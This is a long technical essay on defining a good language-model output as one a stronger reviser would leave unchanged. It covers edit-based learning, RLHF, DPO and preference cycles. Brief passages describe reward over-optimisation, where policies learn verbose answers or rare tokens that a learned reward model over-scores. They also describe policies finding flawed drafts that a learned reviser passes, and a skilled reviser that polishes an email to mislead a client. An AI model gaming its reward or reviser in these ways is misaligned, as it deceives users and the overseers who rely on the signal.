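# Defining a good output as one a stronger reviser would leave unchanged

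## What does it mean to call an output good because a reviser would leave it unchanged?

Anyone who trains an AI system has to decide what counts as a good output. One way is to choose a reviser, which can be a person, a stronger model or a person with AI help, and call an output good if that reviser would leave it unchanged. In mathematics, a fixed point is an input that a procedure returns unchanged, so a good output is a fixed point of revision.

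A project manager asks a language model to write an email telling a client that delivery will slip by a week. She deletes an apology that she finds grovelling, corrects the new date and sends the email. By this definition the draft was not a good output, and her two edits show where it fell short. If she had sent it unchanged, it would have been a good output, at least with her as the reviser.

Let x be the prompt and anything else the model could see, such as the manager's calendar. Let y be the draft and y′ the text the reviser returns. People do not edit the same way every time, so we model the reviser as a probability distribution, q(y′ | x, y), over the texts she might return. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation for people who work with writing and coding assistants, and calls the case y′ = y an "empty edit".

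### Unedited, unbeatable and stationary

At least three different conditions go under the description "revision changes nothing", and they are easy to mix up.

Under the strictest definition, an output is good if the reviser makes no edits. The edit cost, usually the number of words or tokens the reviser inserts, deletes or replaces, is then zero. Leaving a draft unchanged once doesn't show that it is good, because the reviser may have been in a hurry. Misra and colleagues average the edit cost over all the ways the reviser might respond to the draft, and this average is zero only if the reviser would always leave the draft unchanged.

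Real text does not reliably meet this standard. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 polish 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference for ten rounds, each time starting from the previous version. At the default temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, 94% of the abstracts came back unchanged in at least one round. Only 56% did in the tenth round, so 19 of the 50 were changed again after a round in which the model had left them alone. Even at temperature 0, where the same input should in principle give the same output, this happened to 4 of the 50. Wu and colleagues therefore also use a looser test, which a text passes if, for two rounds in a row, the edits come to less than 2% of the text and the length changes by less than 3%. Every abstract passed it, on average within two and a half rounds.

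An unbeatable output is a different thing, because it depends on what people prefer and not on what a reviser does. Defining it takes a preference function, p(y′ ≻ y | x), which gives the probability that a person drawn at random from some population prefers y′ to y as a response to x. A draft is unbeatable if no alternative scores above one half against it. Ties aside, this is what voting theory calls a Condorcet winner, and Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, take it as the natural optimum wherever one exists. (When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, none does.)

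A reviser may change an output that no alternative would beat in a majority vote, or leave unchanged one that some alternative would beat. For example, a fussy manager might rewrite an email that no majority would want rewritten, while a tired manager might send one that nearly everybody could improve. Being left unchanged and being unbeaten are equivalent for a reviser who edits exactly when some alternative would win a majority, but that reviser would have to search through every possible email.

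The weakest condition is that a collection of drafts has a stationary distribution, meaning that the proportions of different drafts stay the same after revision even while single drafts keep changing. For example, in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a model repeatedly checks and rewrites its answers to mathematics problems. If p_IC is the chance that a round turns an incorrect answer into a correct one, and p_CI is the chance of the reverse, the share of correct answers settles at p_IC / (p_IC + p_CI). With chances of 20% and 5%, an average of 80 out of 100 answers end up correct, and each later round repairs about four answers and spoils about four others. If the two chances are swapped, the mix is just as stable, but only about 20 answers are correct.

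Stationarity therefore doesn't guarantee quality, and "fixed point" in a paper may mean only stationarity. For instance, Misra and colleagues prove that repeated editing approaches a fixed point if the user has some minimum chance of producing the best response in any round and her edits satisfy a symmetry condition. Their fixed point is a distribution over responses, so the user may still edit an individual email drawn from it.

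### How the definition differs from imitation and reward

Most language model training starts from a different idea of a good output. The model being trained is a policy, a rule that assigns each possible response y a probability π(y | x) given the prompt x.

The oldest approach is imitation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with well-written responses and adjust the policy to make those responses more probable. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) list the drawbacks: good demonstrations are expensive, a fixed set of them does not adapt when people's wishes change, and qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct example. The reviser's standard differs most from imitation on the last point. The manager might happily have sent any of ten different emails, and all ten are good under the reviser's standard.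 Fine-tuning on the one she wrote makes that one more probable but does not mark the other nine as equally acceptable.

The other main approach is to maximise a learned reward, the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a model that gives each response a score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model:

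p(y′ ≻ y | x) = σ(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A lead of one point means that about 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a lead of two points means that about 88% do. These percentages depend only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. Because scores rank responses in a single order, the model can't represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

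Developers then train the policy to produce high-scoring responses, but penalise it for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model from which training started. They measure this difference by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all responses of π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). If the new policy gives half of its probability to a response that the reference policy produced once in a hundred times, that response alone adds about 2 to the sum. Developers include the penalty because the reward is only an estimate. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes policies that learn to give confident, wordy answers, or to repeat rare tokens, because the reward model scores them highly. He considers this over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF, since the reward is itself a learned model.

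Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. For any reward, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Solving for the reward gives β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so developers can substitute the expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that this simple procedure, which uses no reinforcement learning, did about as well as existing methods or better. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty remains implicit in the comparison with π_ref.

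Revision has a natural stopping point, when the reviser has nothing left to change, whereas a reward can always go higher. In practice the distinction is less sharp, because edits can be turned into other training signals. The negative of the edit cost is a reward, the manager's corrected email is a demonstration, and the corrected email paired with the original is a comparison. Misra and colleagues derive all three from the same edits. Nor does the stopping point prevent over-optimisation if the reviser is a learned model too, because a policy optimised hard enough can find flawed drafts that the reviser leaves unchanged. The main difference is in what the person or model supplying the standard has to do.

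### Judging a draft that is already on the page

Under this definition, the manager only has to look at one email and find what is wrong with it. She doesn't have to describe the ideal email or compare this one with every other email she might have received.

Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, argue that this also makes learning easier. The data probably doesn't include the best possible response to a prompt, especially if the candidates were written by a language model that performs below human level. But every comparison contains some information about how to turn a worse response into a better one, and a model can learn that step and then repeat it. *Reflect* (2026), which describes a method for checking answers against written principles, notes that models trained to follow instructions are better at noticing that an answer breaks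 a principle than at writing a compliant answer from scratch.

That is encouraging, but the claim applies when the model is given written principles. It is harder to notice flaws when nobody has said what to look for. Pásztor and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models that were told to correct themselves, but not trained to do so, made their answers worse. A local judgment is also limited to what the reviser can see. If the manager hasn't heard that the client cancelled the order, she will send an otherwise flawless email about the delivery.

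### What "stronger" can mean

This is why discussions of the idea usually ask for a *stronger* reviser, and the word covers several things.

A stronger reviser can be one with more knowledge, such as a colleague who has heard about the cancellation and would stop the email. Stronger can also mean having more time. Misra and colleagues simulate a "strong" user who edits for every preference on a list and a "weak" one who attends to only some of them in any one session. If the list has four preferences, the draft violates one, and the weak user checks two at random, the weak user will leave the draft unchanged half the time. A stronger reviser might instead have more tools, such as access to the order system, which would have shown the cancellation. Or the reviser might have better values. If the email blames a supplier who did nothing wrong, a reviser with perfect information and plenty of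 time might still leave that sentence in because it makes the email more effective.

In the simulation, the weak user checks only part of the strong user's list, so any output that passes the strong user also passes the weak one. Actual revisers don't fall into such a simple ranking. A lawyer and a friend revising an email to a client would each change things that the other would leave alone, and it is unclear which of them is the stronger reviser.

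A more skilled reviser can produce worse outputs if its values are bad. If it wants to mislead the client, it will keep revising the email until it misleads well, so the outputs that survive revision get worse as the reviser's skill increases. In milder cases, a reviser can make a text worse without any bad intent. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) compared how people and language models edit arguments that are inappropriate for a discussion. People tended to make self-contained changes that kept the meaning, while the models scattered their edits and often changed the meaning noticeably. It would be strange to call an edit an improvement if the text no longer makes the writer's argument, even if the text is fluent and the editor is capable.

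The most ambitious sense of "stronger" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would do what people would want if they were in a better position to judge. Juggins (2025) lists the conditions in *How to specify an alignment target*: people would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it did, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The list doesn't include better values, so presumably they have to follow from the other conditions. Whether they would is a question about whose idealised corrections should count, and machine learning can't settle it.

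Juggins also separates the rough idea behind an alignment target from its detailed specification and from the form a training process can use. In these terms, "good is what a stronger reviser leaves alone" is still a rough idea. Nearly all of its content depends on which reviser is chosen, and the definition is only as good as that choice.

### An idea without a founding paper

No single paper sets this out as a general account of good outputs. The pieces turn up in separate places, for separate purposes.

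Choi and colleagues come closest to stating this definition when they describe the best policy as the one whose responses an optimal improver can improve least. In a similar setup from Pásztor and colleagues, a Leader answers first and learns to give answers that remain strong after a Follower sees them and tries to beat them. Both papers judge answers by a population's preferences, which puts them close to the unbeatable output. Wu and colleagues define fixed points of revision exactly, but they call the end state "model-preferred", which is more careful than "good". They had a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judge ten of the abstracts, and it chose the final version every time. This is some evidence that the style improved, although it consists of one language model approving of another's taste.

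The most literal version of this definition comes from image generation. In *Idempotent Generative Network*, Shocher and colleagues (2023) train a network to return real images unchanged and to map every other input to an output that it would also return unchanged. The target set is the set of inputs that the network returns unchanged. In machine translation, researchers were already scoring systems in 2006 by how many edits a person needed to make the output fluent and correct in meaning.

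This definition resembles an older idea in philosophy, reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls introduced in 1971. A person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they no longer conflict. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) adapts this idea into a learning method for language models, and *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) likens cycles of critique and revision in training to the same process. The likeness is only partial because, as the 2025 paper points out, a model that revises its answers against a fixed list of rules does not revise the rules, whereas reflective equilibrium allows the principles to change too.

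### Where the definition could fail

Three worries come up wherever people have tried to use the idea.

One problem is that the definition inherits the reviser's biases. Flaws that she likes or fails to notice will survive revision. Lambert observes that average users often prefer longer answers, so a policy trained on the judgments of such revisers will write longer emails.

A reviser may also leave an output unchanged for some reason other than its quality, which makes the output a degenerate fixed point. In the extreme case, the reviser returns every draft unchanged, so every draft counts as good. *A Non-Adversarial Approach to Idempotent Generative Modelling* (2025) makes this point about image networks, where a function that returns every input unchanged satisfies the fixed-point condition perfectly. Shocher and colleagues had to add a separate training term to keep the set of unchanged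 inputs small. The failure is harder to spot with text. A manager may send an email unchanged because it is too vague to object to, or because it is so long that she stopped reading.

The remaining worry is distribution shift, where the prompts, drafts, people or reviser in use differ from those in training. A model that has learned from this manager's edits to client emails may next have to write to a bereaved colleague, or work for her successor. Manners also change over time. Juggins remarks that he would struggle with the social rules of Jane Austen's England, and a reviser from that period would presumably correct much in an email that a reviser today would leave unchanged.

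## When does such an output exist, and when is it the best one?

An email that the manager sends unchanged may still be worse than the best one she could have received. How much worse depends on how reliably she improves drafts, and a short inequality expresses this dependence exactly.

The inequality comes from coactive learning, a setting in which a system proposes something, such as a list of search results, and the user responds with a somewhat better version. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, assign each output y a utility U(x, y), which measures what it is worth to the user, and write y* for the output with the highest utility. They then assume that a revision y′ satisfies

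U(x, y′) − U(x, y) ≥ α · [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)] − ξ.

The square brackets contain the gap between the draft and the best output. The improvement rate α, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the share of that gap one revision must close, and ξ is an allowance for mistakes. Suppose the best email is worth 1, α is 0.2 and ξ is 0.05. A reviser must then turn a draft worth 0.5 into one worth at least 0.55.

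If the reviser returns the draft unchanged, the left side is zero, and rearranging gives

gap ≤ ξ / α.

In the example, an email that the reviser leaves unchanged is at most 0.25 short of the best one. If the improvement rate were half as large and the allowance for mistakes (ξ) stayed the same, the gap could be as large as 0.5. With no allowance (ξ = 0), the reviser leaves only the best outputs unchanged.

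The inequality also shows that a draft can get close to the best output even if the reviser keeps changing it. Each revision leaves a gap of at most (1 − α) times the old gap, plus ξ. With the numbers above, a gap that starts at 1 is at most 0.33 after ten rounds, and this bound continues to fall towards 0.25 with further rounds.

The reviser also doesn't have to leave the best output unchanged. Its gap is zero, so the inequality lets her make it worse by up to ξ. She could replace the best email with one worth 0.95 and change it back in the next round without violating the condition. The condition guarantees that an unchanged output exists, and that it is the best one, only when ξ is zero and there is a single best output.

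Shivaswamy and Joachims also consider a weaker version, in which the inequality has to hold only on average over the revisions the user might make. The bound then covers only drafts that she would leave unchanged every time, not one that she happened to send without reading.

### How much the bound tells us

Shivaswamy and Joachims point out that any behaviour fits the inequality if ξ is large enough. If a reviser leaves unchanged a draft that is 0.4 short of the best, then ξ must be at least 0.4α, so the bound ξ/α is at least 0.4. The bound is useful only if we have a separate reason to think ξ is small.

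There is some evidence that users' revisions tend to be improvements. Shivaswamy and Joachims took records of 16 students who had answered questions using Google, and moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the first ranking. Based on five assessors' judgments of the results' relevance, the new ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The clicks remained informative even for students who had received the results in reverse order.

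This is weaker than what the inequality requires, because a revision has to help at least in proportion to the gap. In most of the remaining 30% of queries, the ranking did not change, because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. A student who clicks nothing may have read the answer on the results page or given up.

### Traps for a reviser who makes small changes

The inequality fails for a reviser who can't get from a decent draft to a much better one through small improvements. Suppose an email has three versions, arranged in order. The first is formal throughout and worth 0.6. The second is half formal and half friendly, reads as if two people had written it, and is worth 0.5. The third is friendly throughout and worth 1.0. The reviser moves only to a neighbouring version, and only if it is better, so a reviser who starts with the first version leaves it unchanged even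 though the third is better.

She leaves the formal email unchanged, although it is 0.4 short of the best. With α = 0.2 and ξ = 0.05, the inequality requires a gain of at least 0.03. She gained nothing, so the bound of 0.25 doesn't apply to her. She correctly judges that the half-and-half email is worse. She would also leave the friendly email unchanged, so the email she ends up with depends on where she started.

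*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) studies experts who revise in this way. The expert makes one local change at a time and stops when no available change would improve the result by at least κ, the smallest gain worth the effort. In one experiment, the task is to find a cheap route through 20 points. The simulated expert removes two links and reconnects the route whenever this saves at least 0.1. When it stops, no single reconnection would save that much, but a very different route might be far cheaper.

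The threshold can also make a reviser stop before reaching the best output. If the half-and-half email were worth 0.65, every step towards the friendly version would be an improvement, but an expert with a threshold of 0.1 would still stop at 0.6 because the next step would add only 0.05.

This changes what we can guarantee about a learning system. Shivaswamy and Joachims bound the average gap between the system's outputs and the best ones, whereas Goetschalckx and colleagues bound the number of changes the expert makes. The expert could end up making almost no changes while the system still produces formal emails worth 0.6.

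Whether a reviser leaves an output unchanged also depends on which changes she considers. In another of their experiments, the system plans a path by looking two steps ahead, and the expert improves it by reordering three moves in a row. She would change some of the system's paths even if it knew her utility function exactly, because she tries changes that it does not. Similarly, an editor who only corrects sentences may leave a draft alone when an editor willing to start again from a blank page would replace it. The second editor can escape the trap at 0.6, though she needs a lot more time.

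### When the reviser changes every output

We have assumed so far that every output has a utility, so a finite set of outputs always has a best one. If the standard is instead what most people prefer, there may be no best output. Pásztor and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, A, B and C, and three groups of people. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B.

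The 40% and the 25% both prefer A to B, which makes a majority of 65%. Similarly, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A reviser who switches to whatever a majority prefers will change A to C, C to B, and B to A, forever. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when we add up their votes.

Two repairs are available, and they give different answers.

| Response | Beaten by | Majority against it | Share in the Nash solution | Share in the leader-follower solution |
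|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| B | A | 65% | 20% | 0% |
| C | B | 75% | 30% | 0% |

The Nash solution comes from a game in which two policies respond to the same prompt without seeing each other's response, and each tries to produce the response people prefer. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Here, both policies produce A half the time, B a fifth of the time and C the rest. A, B and C each win exactly half of their comparisons against this mix. For A, the win rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.5.

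B appears less often in the mix than C, even though more people have B as their favourite, because B loses to A, the most common response in the mix.

The leader-follower solution is closer to how editing works, because the Follower sees the Leader's response before replying. It answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. The Leader therefore commits to A, which loses by the least. Using the Nash mix instead would be worse for the Leader, because randomising protects a policy only if its opponent can't see the result. On average, 65.5% of people would prefer the Follower's reply to a response drawn from the mix, compared with 60% if the Leader always produced A.

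Neither repair produces an unchanged output, because the Follower still replaces A every time. A is just the response that does best in the comparison. If a report describes a model as trained to "the equilibrium", readers may want to ask which game the developers meant.

Pásztor and colleagues prove that the leader-follower game always has a solution in which neither side randomises, although there can be several when responses tie. Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference policy makes the solution unique, provided that the reference policy gives every response some chance. The penalty also changes the solution. With a reference policy that treats the three responses equally, a penalty weight of 0.1 on the Leader and a Follower who always picks the winner, the Leader produces A only 55% of the time, B 33% and C 12%. (How developers train the two players is a separate matter, which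 comes up later.)

The cycle also matters less if the output is for one person. Someone who likes B best will reject A, reject the Follower's C, then receive B and stop. Three responses are always enough. If she drew three responses from the Nash mix instead, she would have only a 49% chance of seeing B. Pásztor and colleagues make this argument for groups of equal size. It suggests that the lack of an output the reviser would leave unchanged is mainly a problem for a model that has to give everybody the same response.

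### How often there is no unbeatable output

Cycles may be common in practice. Pásztor and colleagues took 20 responses to each prompt in a validation set and compared every pair, using five scoring models as stand-in voters, including one that scored helpfulness and another that scored verbosity. For 57% of the prompts, the majority preferences contained at least one cycle.

The 57% figure is an upper limit, ties aside, on the share of prompts for which those 20 responses had no winner, because a cycle can occur among responses that all lose to another one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three responses beat one another in a circle while a fourth beats all of them, with majorities of 51% to 53%. Some of the cycles may also be errors, because the scoring models used as voters agreed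 with human ratings on only 59% to 78% of held-out comparisons.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, there is at most one unbeatable response, and that the Nash solution is a single response exactly when an unbeatable one exists. They then ask how likely an unbeatable response is to exist when people's rankings are partly random. In their model, each response has a weight, and a person builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses, with heavier responses more likely to be drawn.

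As the number of responses grows, the chance that one of them is unbeatable falls towards zero. With three people voting, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses, so a pool a hundred times larger is about ten times less likely to contain an unbeatable response.

The proof assumes that the weights stay within fixed limits, however many responses there are. That seems reasonable for a request such as "write me a poem", which has endless responses of similar appeal, but it describes an arithmetic problem poorly, because nearly everyone will rank the correct answer first. So I expect unbeatable outputs to be most common where there is a right answer, and rare in the open-ended writing tasks where people most want a reviser's judgment.

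A single model can also cycle between versions of a text, without any voting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had several models paraphrase their own output for 15 rounds. The texts tended to settle into two alternating versions, each similar to the text from two rounds earlier. The pattern persisted when the researchers switched between prompts or models, and it also appeared when they asked models to polish a text.

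For polishing, the average similarity to the text two rounds earlier was 0.86, where 1 means identical. A text that had stopped changing would score 1, so better evidence of alternation is that neighbouring versions differed more than versions two rounds apart. Wang and colleagues suggest that the text alternates because the tasks are reversible, since the original text is itself a valid paraphrase of its paraphrase. An instruction to paraphrase also practically forbids leaving the text alone. Most of the GPT-5.5 polishing runs described earlier did leave the text unchanged for at least one round, so the result probably depends on the model and the instructions.

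### When repeated revision settles on one mix

The proof by Misra and colleagues that repeated editing approaches one mix of drafts, wherever it starts, rests on two conditions. Write π*(y | x) for the share of draft y in that target mix. Their symmetry condition, the balance condition, is

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x).

If the target mix contains four times as much of A as of B, the reviser has to be four times as likely to change B to A as to change A to B. The same number of drafts then move in each direction, so revision leaves the mix unchanged.

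The other condition is that, whatever draft she receives, the reviser has at least some probability γ of returning the best response. Together the two conditions give what Misra and colleagues call a contraction:

distance after one round ≤ (1 − γ) × distance before it.

The distance here is the total variation distance between the current mix and the target, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the drafts' shares. It shrinks because at least a fraction γ of revisions lead to the best response regardless of the draft, so that part of the result doesn't depend on the starting mix. Only the remaining 1 − γ can preserve any of the old difference.

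Suppose there are two drafts, A and B, and the reviser changes A to B 10% of the time and B to A 40% of the time. The balance condition holds for a target of 80% A and 20% B. If every draft starts as B, the share of A rises from 0% to 40%, 60%, 70% and 75% over the first four rounds, and approaches 80%. The distance to the target shrinks by a factor of 0.5 each round, a little faster than the factor of 0.6 that the lemma guarantees for γ = 0.4.

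At the end, the reviser still changes 16% of the drafts, half from A to B and half from B to A, so the mix stays the same but the reviser doesn't reliably leave either A or B unchanged. The mix also doesn't minimise editing, because the reviser would change only 10% of the drafts from a model that always produced A.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, found the same arithmetic in practice. They asked language models the same question again after each answer, for five rounds, and measured how often a model kept a correct answer and how often it fixed a wrong one in a single round. Those two rates and the starting accuracy predicted later accuracy well across eight models and eight datasets. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same.

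They also tested a special case where a perfect checker stops the model from abandoning a correct answer. Accuracy then climbed towards 100%. In the two-draft example, the reviser would never change A to B, and 92% of the drafts would be A after five rounds. Revision ends in unchanged outputs only if there is a draft the reviser never changes, or a set of drafts she treats as equally final.

### What the balance condition assumes

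The minimum probability γ is enough by itself to guarantee that revision settles on one mix, but the balance condition is needed to show that it is the mix we wanted. Without the minimum, revision may never settle. Suppose a reviser always changes A to B and B to A, as in the alternating paraphrases. A half-and-half mix satisfies the balance condition, but if every draft starts as A, the share of A alternates between 1 and 0.

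That is a strong assumption, because the reviser's edits must already occur in the right proportions with respect to the target before training starts. Misra and colleagues define the target as the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, with the negative of the expected edit cost as the reward. Suppose that changing one draft to the other costs 1, so that A has an expected cost of 0.1 and B has one of 0.4, and that the reference policy gives them equal probability. The target then contains 80% A only if β is about 0.22. With β = 0.1, the target would contain 95% A, but the reviser would still bring the mix to 80%.

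Misra and colleagues give an example in which all their assumptions hold, which shows that the assumptions are consistent with one another. In the example, the user ignores the draft, returning the best response with some extra probability and otherwise picking at random from all the responses. Such a user is not really editing, so the example gives little reason to expect the assumptions to hold for people who do edit.

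With three or more drafts, the balance condition also rules out circular editing. A reviser who changes A to C, C to B and B to A, each 30% of the time, eventually ends up with each draft a third of the time, but the balance condition fails because she never makes the reverse changes.

Some language models seem to avoid such circles. *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26) and had to produce another. With GPT-5 Nano, the researchers found 140 sets of three words for which they could measure the probability of changing each word into each of the others. Within measurement error, the probabilities of going round each loop one way multiplied to the same number as the probabilities of going round the other way, as the balance condition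 requires.

Song and colleagues also recorded about 50,000 changes made by an agent that rewrote mathematical formulas to fit data. They gave each formula a single score, chosen to explain which way the changes tended to go. Under the balance condition, the difference between two formulas' scores should match the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of changing the first into the second and the probability of changing it back. The correlation between the score differences and these log ratios was 0.92.

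These results make the balance condition more plausible for models than it first looks, although the loop test can't detect a cycle of changes that a model makes in only one direction. The models were producing words and formulas, and people editing emails may behave differently. More importantly, Song and colleagues worked out the scores from the changes, so the mix they describe is whatever the models drift towards, and the formulas the agent favoured did not necessarily fit the data any better.

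## What can a model learn from the edits people make?

When the manager corrects an email, her version is usually better than the original, though it may be far from the best email she could have sent. Coactive learning shows that a system can improve steadily from such pairs without receiving an ideal output or a rating.

### Learning from slightly better versions

Shivaswamy and Joachims call their basic algorithm the preference perceptron. It describes each output by a list of numbers φ(x, y), called features, which for an email might measure warmth and brevity. The algorithm assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum of these features, w*·φ(x, y), but it has no access to her weights w*. Its own weights w start at zero, and it repeats three steps:

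1. Show the user the output y with the highest score w·φ(x, y).
2. Receive her revision y′.
3. Add φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y) to w.

Suppose a draft measures 0.2 for warmth and 0.9 for brevity, and the manager's version measures 0.6 and 0.7. The system adds 0.4 to its weight for warmth and subtracts 0.2 from its weight for brevity, so later emails will tend to be warmer and longer.

The proof that this works compares how long the vector w can become with how far the edits move it towards w*. Let R be the greatest length of any feature vector, so that each update adds a vector of length at most 2R. Because the draft had the highest score under w, the dot product of this added vector with w is zero or negative, so the squared length of w grows by at most 4R² per round. After T rounds, w is at most 2R√T long.

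Each update also raises w*·w by exactly the utility that the user's revision gained. The total gain over T rounds therefore equals w*·w, which can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, 2R√T · ‖w*‖. In other words, large improvements have to become rare. Each revision gains at least α times the gap between the draft and the best output, minus the allowance ξ, so small gains imply small gaps:

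average gap ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (average ξ) / α.

With R = ‖w*‖ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the first term is 0.2 for an improvement rate α of 0.1 and 0.04 for a rate of 0.5. Halving this term takes four times as many rounds. The second term is the same ξ/α that limited the quality of unchanged drafts, and more rounds don't shrink it. If α is 0.5 and the allowance averages 0.05, the second term is 0.1, which is more than the first term's 0.04.

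Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general. Their proof uses a sequence in which every prompt depends on a feature that no earlier prompt involved, so past edits don't help. Ordinary work is more repetitive. In their simulated search-ranking task, cutting the required improvement rate from 1 to 0.1 increased the average gap by much less than a factor of ten, partly because the simulated revisions often improved the output by more than the required minimum.

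Because a language model doesn't have a short list of features with fixed weights, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, replace the perceptron with any method that learns which of two responses is better. The average gap is then at most that method's average loss divided by α, plus the same error term. In practice, they sample one or more responses, show the one the current policy rates highest, and train with DPO on that response and its revision.

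Their editor was another language model, already trained for the task. In one version of the experiment, it generated several responses and returned the one that improved on the draft the least. In another, it rewrote only the end of the draft, and the writer could learn even when only the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of a summary were rewritten. The writer also kept improving late in training, when more than 35% of the revisions made the summaries worse.

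GPT-4 preferred summaries from the model trained on edits to the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on choices between two of its own responses. Tucker and colleagues say this is because an editor can supply something the model would rarely have produced by itself. That advantage depends on the editor knowing the task well, as this one did.

### Writing the preference down

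*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns a user's preferences from their edits and states them in words. After an edit, GPT-4 compares the two versions and writes a short description of the preference behind the change. For a user who turns every summary into bullet points, the description might be "bullet points". The system stores the description with a numerical representation of the document. When a new document arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and puts the result in the prompt. The model's weights stay the same, and the user can read and correct the description.

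Gao and colleagues measure how much a user edits by edit distance, the smallest number of token changes that would turn the draft into the revision. Over 200 tasks with a simulated GPT-4 user, the best variant for each kind of task cut the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. A system that was told the hidden preferences did much better, and the learned descriptions achieved about 37% of that system's reduction on summaries and 78% on emails.

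The simulated user wanted news articles summarized as playful stories and Wikipedia pages summarized as bullet points. Summaries from systems that inferred one preference for all documents needed more editing than summaries from a system that learned nothing. So an edit is evidence about what the user wants in a particular situation, and the situation is often harder to infer than the preference.

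### One edit as a demonstration, a comparison and a cost

An edit can serve as any of these three training signals, and Misra and colleagues work out when each is best.

The first option is to fine-tune on the revised texts as demonstrations. This works well if a single edit fixes most of what is wrong with the draft. If the manager corrects the date but is too busy to delete the grovelling apology, fine-tuning trains the model to write such apologies. In the theory, one round of editing closes only part of the distance between the reference policy and the target, which leaves an error that more data can't remove. This error grows with that distance and shrinks as the reviser becomes more likely to return the best response.

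DPO makes the weaker assumption that the revision is better than the draft, which holds even if the revision keeps the apology. Misra and colleagues' guarantee for DPO has no such permanent error, but it relies on the balance condition and requires more data if the logged pairs poorly represent the responses the trained model might produce.

The remaining option is to fit a model that predicts how much editing any draft will need, then train the policy, under a KL penalty, to write drafts that need little. This method doesn't need the balance condition. It uses data most efficiently when the amount of editing is a simple function of the draft and the original model already produces good responses fairly often. To guard against wrong predictions for unfamiliar drafts, the theoretical version assumes the most editing that is consistent with the log. Computing this is generally impractical,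 and Misra and colleagues left the method out of their experiments.

They tested the others with Llama 3.1 8B as the writer and Qwen 3 32B as the simulated user, on 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. They collected separate edits from the strong user and the weak one, who overlooks some preferences, and always used the strong user for the final test. The table shows the edit distance divided by draft length, averaged over 200 test tasks and three runs.

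| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, fine-tuning nearly halves the cost when trained on the strong user's edits and barely changes it when trained on the weak user's, as the theory predicts. On emails, DPO does equally well with either user's edits. The theory does not explain why DPO trained on the strong user's edits produces worse summaries than no training.

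One likely reason is that the DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, also saw DPO collapse on pairs that differed by one small edit. DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of the two texts, but it can do so while making both less likely. The combined loss adds the fine-tuning objective, which pushes the probability of the revised text back up. That may be why the combined loss did so well on summaries, although on emails with the weak user it was hardly better than no training.

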